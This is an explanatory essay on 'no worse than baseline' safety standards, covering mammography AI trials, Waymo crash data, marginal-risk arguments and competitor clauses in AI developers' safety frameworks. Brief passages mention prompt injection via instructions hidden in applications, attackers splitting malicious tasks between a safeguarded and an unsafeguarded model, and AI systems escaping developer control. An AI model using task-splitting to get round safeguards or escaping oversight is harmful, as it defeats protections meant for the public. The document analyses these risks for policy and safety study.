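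Medicine has the most exact procedure for showing "no worse". Researchers run a non-inferiority trial when a new treatment is cheaper, gentler or quicker than the standard one and they want to know whether patients lose anything important by switching. Before seeing any data, they choose an outcome, such as death within a year, and set a margin for how much worse the new treatment can be. They try to refute the hypothesis that it is worse by at least that margin. They assign patients to the two treatments at random, count the outcomes and calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data. If even the worst difference in the interval is smaller than the margin, they declare the new treatment non-inferior. If the interval crosses the margin, they have not shown non-inferiority, although the treatment may still be just as good.

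An ordinary trial starts from the hypothesis that the treatments don't differ. "No significant difference" means only that the trial did not find enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, and small trials often miss real differences. Suppose 4 of 200 patients die on the old treatment and 8 of 200 on the new one. Deaths have doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.3 points more. If manufacturers could claim equal safety on this basis, they would have an incentive to run trials that are as small as possible. The same data would fail a non-inferiority trial with a margin of one percentage point, because the interval includes increases larger than that.

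Swedish researchers used the procedure in MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

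*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which enrolled 105,934 women. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. The margin allowed these cancers to be up to 20% more common with AI. They occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the upper limit was below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

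AusDoc's headline claims more than the trial established. The 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the interval includes an 18% rise. At a standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000, the data are consistent with anything from about 620 fewer interval cancers per million women to about 320 more. But other results favour the AI. Screening with it caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and gave no more false alarms. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarizes earlier analyses, which found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Better detection makes a hidden rise in missed cancers less plausible, so the overall case is stronger than the narrow pass suggests.

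The margin itself is a value judgement. In this trial it meant tolerating up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for the other benefits, including the time of radiologists, who are in short supply. Statistics can show whether a system stays within the margin, but someone has to defend the margin to the women. The procedure also assumes that the standard method works, because a treatment can easily be no worse than a useless one. And careless trials make success easier. If some patients in each group receive the other group's treatment by mistake, the groups look more alike, which helps anyone trying to show that they are alike. (If each approved system becomes the baseline for the next, small losses can also add up.)

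### Comparison when nobody can check the answer

MASAI's researchers could wait two years and count the cancers. For decisions with no such outcome to count, MARIA offers three kinds of test. The first measures predictability, for instance by giving a system the same document ten times, or rewording it, and checking whether it gives the same score. The second measures capability, such as speed and agreement with human reviewers. In the third, two systems play scored games against each other, such as a debate in which each tries to change the other's stated belief.

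Chen and colleagues applied the first two kinds to an organization that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their totals differ by too much. A language model would replace one of the first two scorers. The model's scores were stable when it repeated the task, but slightly more sensitive to rewording than a person's. It scored at a systematically different level from the humans, and it agreed with a human less often than two humans agreed with each other. There were also signs that the change might favour large vendors, and it created a new vulnerability to instructions hidden in the applications.

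These are useful to know before replacing a reviewer, but they don't show who is right. A reviewer who marks down every small firm is consistent, and when the model disagrees with a human, either could be mistaken. The method also assumes that the risk from the two human reviewers is tolerable and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards. Someone worried about AI safety may want to test that second assumption. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* concedes that many AI systems are compared with human or automated processes that nobody formally certified, so a "no worse than baseline" argument no longer proves safety deductively and has to rely on statistics and inference.

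### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the best case for a comparative standard for AI, because the harm is easy to recognize and there is a huge amount of data on human drivers. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had lower rates than human drivers of crashes that caused injuries, caused serious injuries or set off airbags, and that these differences were statistically significant. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower.

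Waymo's own figures, which use the same methods, now cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo had about 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. Robotaxi companies have had to report even the slightest scrape, while human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, so comparing the raw data would be unfair to Waymo. To correct for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read the accounts of 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the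 police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes.

Finding no statistically significant harm is weak evidence of safety when the data are sparse. Waymo's cars were in crashes with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human drivers, but this estimate rests on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high. Waymo's later and larger data set is much better evidence, and it shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

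Critics mostly object to using human drivers as the baseline, since they include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a transport news site, considers them far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe", and they distinguish how people drive on average from how well a person could drive. Waymo has tested its software in simulation against a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated for comparison.

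Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics say comparing a new car full of sensors with an ageing fleet mainly proves the value of automatic braking. Insurance data largely counter this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the newest ones.

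A smaller bias in the injury figures comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Waymo points out that its reduction in crashes that set off airbags, which doesn't depend on who is aboard, is about as large. A rate per mile also doesn't account for how many miles are driven. On Waymo's injury figures, total injury crashes would rise only if more than about 82% of its miles replaced no human driving. That seems unlikely, although empty trips between passengers count towards that share.

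All this evidence is about Waymo. Other American companies don't publish their driverless mileage in enough detail, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but the mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash. The president of IIHS, David Harkey, warned that the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Before each release, Waymo argues in a separate safety case that its cars are safe enough, rather than treating the comparison with humans as proof.

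### Deaths, and the case for deploying early

Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are rarer. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to go. They took the national rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the chance of a death in any one mile *p* = 0.0000000109. If driverless cars were exactly this deadly, the chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that they are less deadly, that chance has to fall to 5%:

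(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The 3/*n* rule for clean test runs also applies here. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive the required distance.

The distance driverless cars must cover to show they are no worse than human drivers depends on the baseline and on what counts as a failure. The blog Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles. Using the IIHS study's rate for city streets would reduce the distance to about 136 million. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, a single death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but not without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped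 vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage for a statistical test of deaths alone.

Showing that driverless cars are modestly better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. No company would put a car on the road without testing it in other ways first, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the developer's existing confidence. Fewer road miles can then be persuasive, provided the earlier confidence was justified.

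In 2017 Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* that delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths. They modelled allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver, and compared this with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

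A 10% improvement saves few lives while there are few driverless cars. If they drove a tenth of all miles in a country with 35,000 road deaths a year, they would save about 350 people a year. The very large totals depend on the cars spreading and improving, and on early use helping them to improve. This is plausible for cars, because engineers learn from each crash and nearly everyone survives to apply what was learned.

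The proposal is hard to reconcile with Kalra's earlier calculation. If a 20% improvement takes 5 billion miles to demonstrate, a 10% improvement takes roughly four times as many, since the required distance grows with the inverse square of the difference. A regulator who required a 10% improvement could not tell from road data whether a car met that standard until long after approving it. Large improvements can be demonstrated much sooner, which is why the injury results for Waymo are so clear. In practice, a regulator who wants solid evidence will therefore end up requiring more than 10%.

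Bad early deployments can also set the technology back. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to close whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Lower speed limits and automatic braking would also reduce deaths, so the alternative to driverless cars need not be human driving as it is today. These points weaken the case for so low a threshold, though they don't refute Kalra and Groves's main point that delay also harms people.

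### Whether past acceptance makes a risk acceptable

Comparative standards treat the baseline as acceptable, usually because people have put up with it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them members of the League of Women Voters, to judge thirty activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The participants thought that many of the existing risks were too high. So the statistics that Starr read as a record of consent included many risks that people disliked but had not managed to change. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it is enough to show that people can tolerate a risk without approving of it.

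Starr's inference holds only if people knew the risks, could afford alternatives, and had some say in the outcome. Smokers in the 1940s did not know the risks, and people living beside a smelter often had no affordable alternative and no say. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in offices, where people usually consider an existing process acceptable because it has not caused a major failure or because nothing better is available. The second reason no longer applies once an AI system offers something better.

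In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and another group of colleagues argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option has some risk, some benefits and some costs. Someone who drives to work accepts the danger in order to get to their job, and would accept less danger if there were a good train.

In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the resulting mistake the sheer size fallacy: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, and therefore they should accept Y. A company might say that living near its plant is less dangerous than riding a bicycle. But the neighbours can have the bicycle without the plant, so the bicycle's greater risk gives them no reason to accept the plant's. The inference works better when X and Y are alternatives, as when a city must choose between human taxis and driverless ones. Hansson's objection therefore applies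 more strongly to the German and American rules in the table than to GAMAB. The nuclear goals can still be defended if one reads them as a way of choosing a very small number, with the benefits of electricity as the separate reason to accept any risk at all.

Even between true alternatives, the comparison only ranks the options on offer. If human driving is unacceptably dangerous, a car that is no worse is unacceptably dangerous as well. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard followed the comparison to its end in 2017 and argued that once driverless cars are safer than people, it should be illegal for people to drive. Few supporters of a comparative standard want to go that far, but a rule that admits the new system because it is safer gives at least some reason to remove the old one. (A ceiling on total risk is another way to stop a bad baseline from justifying a bad system.)

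### Fewer deaths, but of different people

Suppose human drivers in some country would kill 100 people next year and a driverless fleet would kill 50. Those 50 might all be people whom human drivers would have killed anyway. Or the fleet might kill 10 of those 100 people and 40 others who would have lived, while saving the remaining 90. A comparative test gives the same result in both cases because the total is the same, but in the second, 40 families could truthfully say that their relative would be alive without the driverless cars.

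Early airbags were one such case. By one estimate, frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017, but researchers attribute some 320 deaths up to 2009 to the airbags themselves. Many of those killed were children or small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Manufacturers kept airbags but redesigned them, rather than accepting preventable deaths because airbags saved more lives overall.

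One defence of the fleet is based on the risk each person faces in advance. Nobody knows at the start of the year who will be among the 40. If everyone's chance of dying on the road falls by half, each person has good reason to agree to the change, including those who later turn out to be among the 40. People accept vaccines with rare fatal side effects for the same reason. Human driving would also fail a requirement of actual consent, since pedestrians never consented to it.

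The defence fails if the risk moves from one group to another. Suppose the 100 deaths under human driving are 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians, and the fleet changes this to 5 car occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths have still halved, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half, and pedestrians get little in return. Hansson argues elsewhere that imposing a risk on someone is permissible if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, as when drivers and pedestrians both gain from ambulances that sometimes speed. The pedestrians in this example could fairly object that the system doesn't work to their advantage.

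Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this risk transfer. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he lists it with negligent driving among the things that a net failure rate conceals. A car that hits a child when any careful driver would have avoided the crash has driven negligently, however good its average safety record, and a court would judge that crash rather than the fleet's record. In 2026, American crash investigators opened a case on a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. If a software fault caused the crash, every car in the fleet may have the same fault.

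On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars have not shifted injuries onto people outside them. The company's figures show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Releasing a frontier model is harder to defend this way because the customers get most of the benefit, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. There are also no comparable figures on who is hurt.

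A regulator could respond by applying the margin to each affected group as well as to the total. This would catch the fleet that endangers pedestrians, but it needs much more data, because each group has fewer crashes than the whole. With enough groups, one will also look worse by chance. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers and a regulator tested eleven independent types of crash at the usual 5% significance level, there would be a 43% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

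## Which baseline: the world before AI, earlier models or a competitor's model

In 2024, governments were considering restrictions on AI models with downloadable weights ("open models"), and much of the evidence against these models consisted of dangerous answers they had given to testers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that such an answer shows little if a search engine would have returned the same thing. They proposed testing for marginal risk, which is the risk open models add to that from closed models or older technology such as search engines. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk and states the assumptions behind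 the result. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to existing studies and concluded that the research was too thin to establish the marginal risk.

Their test joins two baselines with an "or". The choice between them mattered less while closed models added little to what a search engine offered. As models improve, a new one can look very dangerous compared with a search engine but add no danger compared with the strongest model already on sale. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen (2025) address this ambiguity in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* by separating a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI models, from a post-AI baseline, a world that includes the riskiest models already available.

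### Five baselines

Suppose a new model would give an untrained person an 11% chance of succeeding at a dangerous laboratory procedure. This figure and the others in the table are invented to show how much the choice of baseline can change the result.

| Baseline | Help the person would otherwise have | Chance of success | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | An expert in the room | 20% | −9 points |
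| The world of 2023 | The internet and the AI models of 2023 | 5% | +6 points |
| The developer's previous model | The company's last release | 9% | +2 points |
| A competitor's model | A rival's comparable product | 10% | +1 point |
| The riskiest model available | The most dangerous model anyone can get | 12% | −1 point |

Human performance is the natural baseline when an AI system takes over someone's work, as with driverless taxis, but it is a poor one for judging the risk of misuse. Few experts would help a stranger with a dangerous procedure, and those who would can help only a few people at a time, whereas a model can help thousands at once. A model could therefore be much more dangerous than a virologist even if it is a worse tutor.

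People use the world of 2023 as a baseline without AI because models then gave little help with weapons, although OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Its great advantage is that it doesn't change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bases its threshold for novel biological weapons on whether a team could use the model in place of rare specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". The disadvantage is that this world no longer exists, which makes it hard to measure. Researchers have to find people and keep them away from AI, and both the internet and society's defences have changed since 2023.

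A developer can compare a new model with its own previous one more easily, because it has full access to both. The British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, made this kind of comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version. The method is good at detecting sudden jumps, but it does not show whether the earlier model was acceptable, so any mistake in that judgement carries over to the next model.

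A competitor's model is harder to examine, and comparing safety against a competitor's product is unusual outside AI. GovAI points out that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a rival's aircraft had killed more people. The nearest precedent is research on viruses, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many laboratories already hold may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI developers mostly don't.

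The riskiest model available may belong to a competitor, or it may be an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Comparing a new model with this baseline correctly measures how much risk that one release adds. If our untrained person would always use the most helpful model in existence, their chance of success is 12% both before and after the release, so the new model makes no difference to them. But under this baseline, one careless release anywhere raises the level of risk that every other developer may match. And a series of comparisons that each find no marginal risk won't show that the chance of success has more than doubled since 2023.

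The pre-AI baseline shows how much risk AI has added in total, while the post-AI baseline shows only how much the next release would add. A company that reports only the second figure may be reporting it accurately, but readers can't tell from it whether the situation is safe.

### What a measured marginal risk looks like

Most estimates of marginal risk come from expert judgement or from tests in which a model answers questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment with people. In it, 153 participants with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from genetic material. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The internet-only group stood in for the pre-AI baseline.

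Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Taken at face value, the marginal risk was slightly negative, but with so few successes, one or two people could have reversed the result. A standard calculation from these counts gives a ratio of success rates of about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripled it.

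The individual tasks gave more information because more people succeeded at them. Participants with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

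The trial found no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out a rise of 50%, or even 150%. If the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin, as drug trials do, and chosen 50%, the trial would not have shown that the models were within it. The results do count against the most alarming predictions, since the models of mid-2025 clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. But they can't support the claim that those models added no risk, and they provide little evidence about the stronger models released since.

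Detecting smaller differences would take far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 7.5%, a trial would need about 1,470 people in each group, roughly nineteen times as many as Hong and colleagues had. To have the same chance of detecting the difference between the competitor's model (10%) and the new one (11%) in the table above, it would need about 14,700 in each group. No developer will run a trial that large before a release. A company that claims its model adds little to the risk from a rival's is therefore relying on benchmarks, expert opinion and whatever the rival has published.

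### The clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers explain how they will manage severe risks. GovAI found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability in a dangerous field and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The requirement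 to keep stronger safeguards limits a race to the bottom, because OpenAI can't lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But if the rival lowers its standards again, whether under a similar clause that lacks this requirement or for another reason, OpenAI may lower its own a second time.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025. What remained was narrower and easier to defend. The company may lower the security around a model, meaning its protection against theft, if publicly available models with weaker security have much the same capabilities. A thief has little reason to steal a model if an equivalent one is free to download. (The EU's Code of Practice appears to allow a comparison of this kind for security.)

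Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario wouldn't occur without "this particular model". If two companies each release a model that is good enough for the same attack, neither model is critical, because attackers could use the other, even though either would have been critical if it were the only one.

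To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to establish that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't raise the total risk. GovAI doubts that companies can establish even the first of these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them, because its tests on its own model were inconclusive. A competitor's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated. Its safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can achieve the same protection. A company that overrates a competitor's model or underrates the competitor's safeguards will conclude that it may relax its own.

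### Anthropic's move away from absolute commitments

Anthropic has gone further than the others and explained its reasons in more detail. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover any developer that was passing or about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy.

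Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised safeguards that would reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic describes the problem with this promise as one of collective action, because the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

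The policy therefore has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following this list unilaterally. A reader can infer that Anthropic is prepared, in some circumstances, to operate at a level of risk it considers too high for the industry.

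The policy does require Anthropic to be open about this. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it judges that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish four further things:

- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, as far as it knows;
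- how much these comparisons influenced its risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a risk report. When the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors, must also explicitly approve the report. This guards against accepting the argument because it is convenient, though everyone who votes was chosen by Anthropic or holds a role it created.

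Appendix A contains the remaining promises about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Under a weaker clause, if one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

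These clauses don't cover the case that prompted the rewrite, in which several companies are level and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in that case, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the appendix doesn't apply. Both promises to delay take effect only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and competitors keep much of that evidence secret.

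The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time and its central standard is a "strong argument". This goes a little too far for the current version, whose duties to publish reports, disclose marginal arguments and seek extra approval are definite enough for an outsider to notice a breach. But these duties are procedural, and Anthropic still decides almost entirely by its own judgement how much risk to accept.

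### The threshold Anthropic expects to cross

The policy soon became relevant when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, in a filing of 10 November 2026 for its stock market listing, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. It based the announcement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had published safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold.

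Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, presumably the part on automated research, just before its stock market listing. The measures include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, ambitious security research, and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. Anthropic would also publish its findings for outside review. These measures all come from the company column, so "activated" does not mean Anthropic must meet the industry standard or stop.

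The threshold was hard to apply. Anthropic had reported in August that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. Zinner relates that evaluators at METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. If analysts with access to the company's private data can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold, a competitor working from public documents is unlikely to.

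Whether Anthropic must now delay under Appendix A depends on its lead. The appendix covers models that the company "will imminently develop", so a forecast may be enough for it to apply, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no rival is close. Techkoll reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, which makes such evidence harder to find. Anthropic has slowed down anyway. It is holding back new models from general release, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei called the delay in training the next model proactive and denied that an incident had caused it. For now, then, the company is voluntarily being more cautious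 than its written promises clearly require.

Anthropic may also change the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to keep human control over the development of frontier models. On 12 November, the most recent item Zinner found on the company's policy page was the August risk report.

### "Others will do it anyway"

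All these clauses depend on the old argument that if one developer doesn't build or release a system, another will, so the first would give up a great deal without protecting anyone. This is true only if another developer has or will soon have an equally dangerous model, that developer would act the same way whatever the first one did, and the people who would have caused harm with the first developer's model could cause the same harm with the other one.

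The last of these requirements is the easiest to check, and GovAI gives several conditions relevant to it. People who want to misuse AI must know about the weaker model. A capable open-weight model that only specialists discuss is not an equal substitute for an app on every phone. They must also be able to switch to it easily. Some models require expensive hardware, an account in another country or the skill to make them run, and these obstacles stop impulsive or incompetent people, though probably not a government or an experienced criminal group.

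Comparing models one at a time can also miss what they can do together. A stronger model with safeguards may refuse to write a malicious program but help with a difficult, innocent-looking part of it, while a weaker model without safeguards writes the rest. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can divide tasks in this way and achieve what neither model would do alone. If the stronger model's developer relaxes its safeguards because the weaker model is already available, it supplies what the weaker model lacked.

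The fourth condition is exposure. Some harms come from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or conversations that make a disturbed person worse, and these grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 million users. Each year the careful one seriously harms 1 user in a million and the careless one harms 5, for a total of 600 people. If the careful company lowers its standard to match its rival's, its chatbot is still no worse than the competitor's, but the total rises to 1,000. The additional 400 people are the careful company's customers, who weren't using the careless chatbot and so weren't already exposed to its risk.

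As with exposure, an AI system that is likely to escape its developer's control is no less likely to do so because a rival has a similar system. A second dangerous model may add little to the risk of misuse, though, because an attacker needs only one. The comparison with competitors is therefore strongest for misuse by well-informed, capable attackers, and weakest for accidents and for AI systems that act on their own.

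The claim that competitors will act in the same way regardless is more speculative. A company that releases a stronger model shows rivals what is possible, gives their investors a reason to spend more, and may push those rivals to cut short their own testing. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of telling possible investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage while warning the public about it. A company near the front of a race helps to set its speed, so it can't treat that speed as fixed. Even when a competitor will catch up, it may take six months, which defenders can use to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an attack.

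### Three developers and a shared catastrophe

An example from a discussion on the forum LessWrong shows what can happen when everyone reasons this way. Three developers are each building a dangerous AI system. Together they create an 89.28% risk of catastrophe, but each adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk already created by the other two.

Two simple assumptions produce these numbers. There is a 90% chance that the technology is dangerous in the first place, and if it is, each developer has an independent 80% chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid it in the dangerous case is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The calculation is then:

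risk with three developers = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.9 × 0.992 = 89.28%

risk with two developers = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.9 × 0.96 = 86.40%

marginal risk of the third = 89.28 − 86.40 = 2.88 points

Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk below 3 points. The three reports add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, so more than 80 points of risk are missing from all of them. A rule that capped each company's marginal risk at 3 points would approve all three. A developer's contribution looks smaller when the other developers are more dangerous. If the other two each had a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the same reckless third developer would have added about 58 points.

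The order in which developers start also matters. The first adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. One could average over all possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value, and assign each developer 29.76 points. These shares do add up to the total, but the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that they are the right guide to action.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the same gap as the reasoning that would acquit both gunmen, because it considers only the effects of each act alone.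 The three developers are in a similar position, except that each of them does add a little risk.

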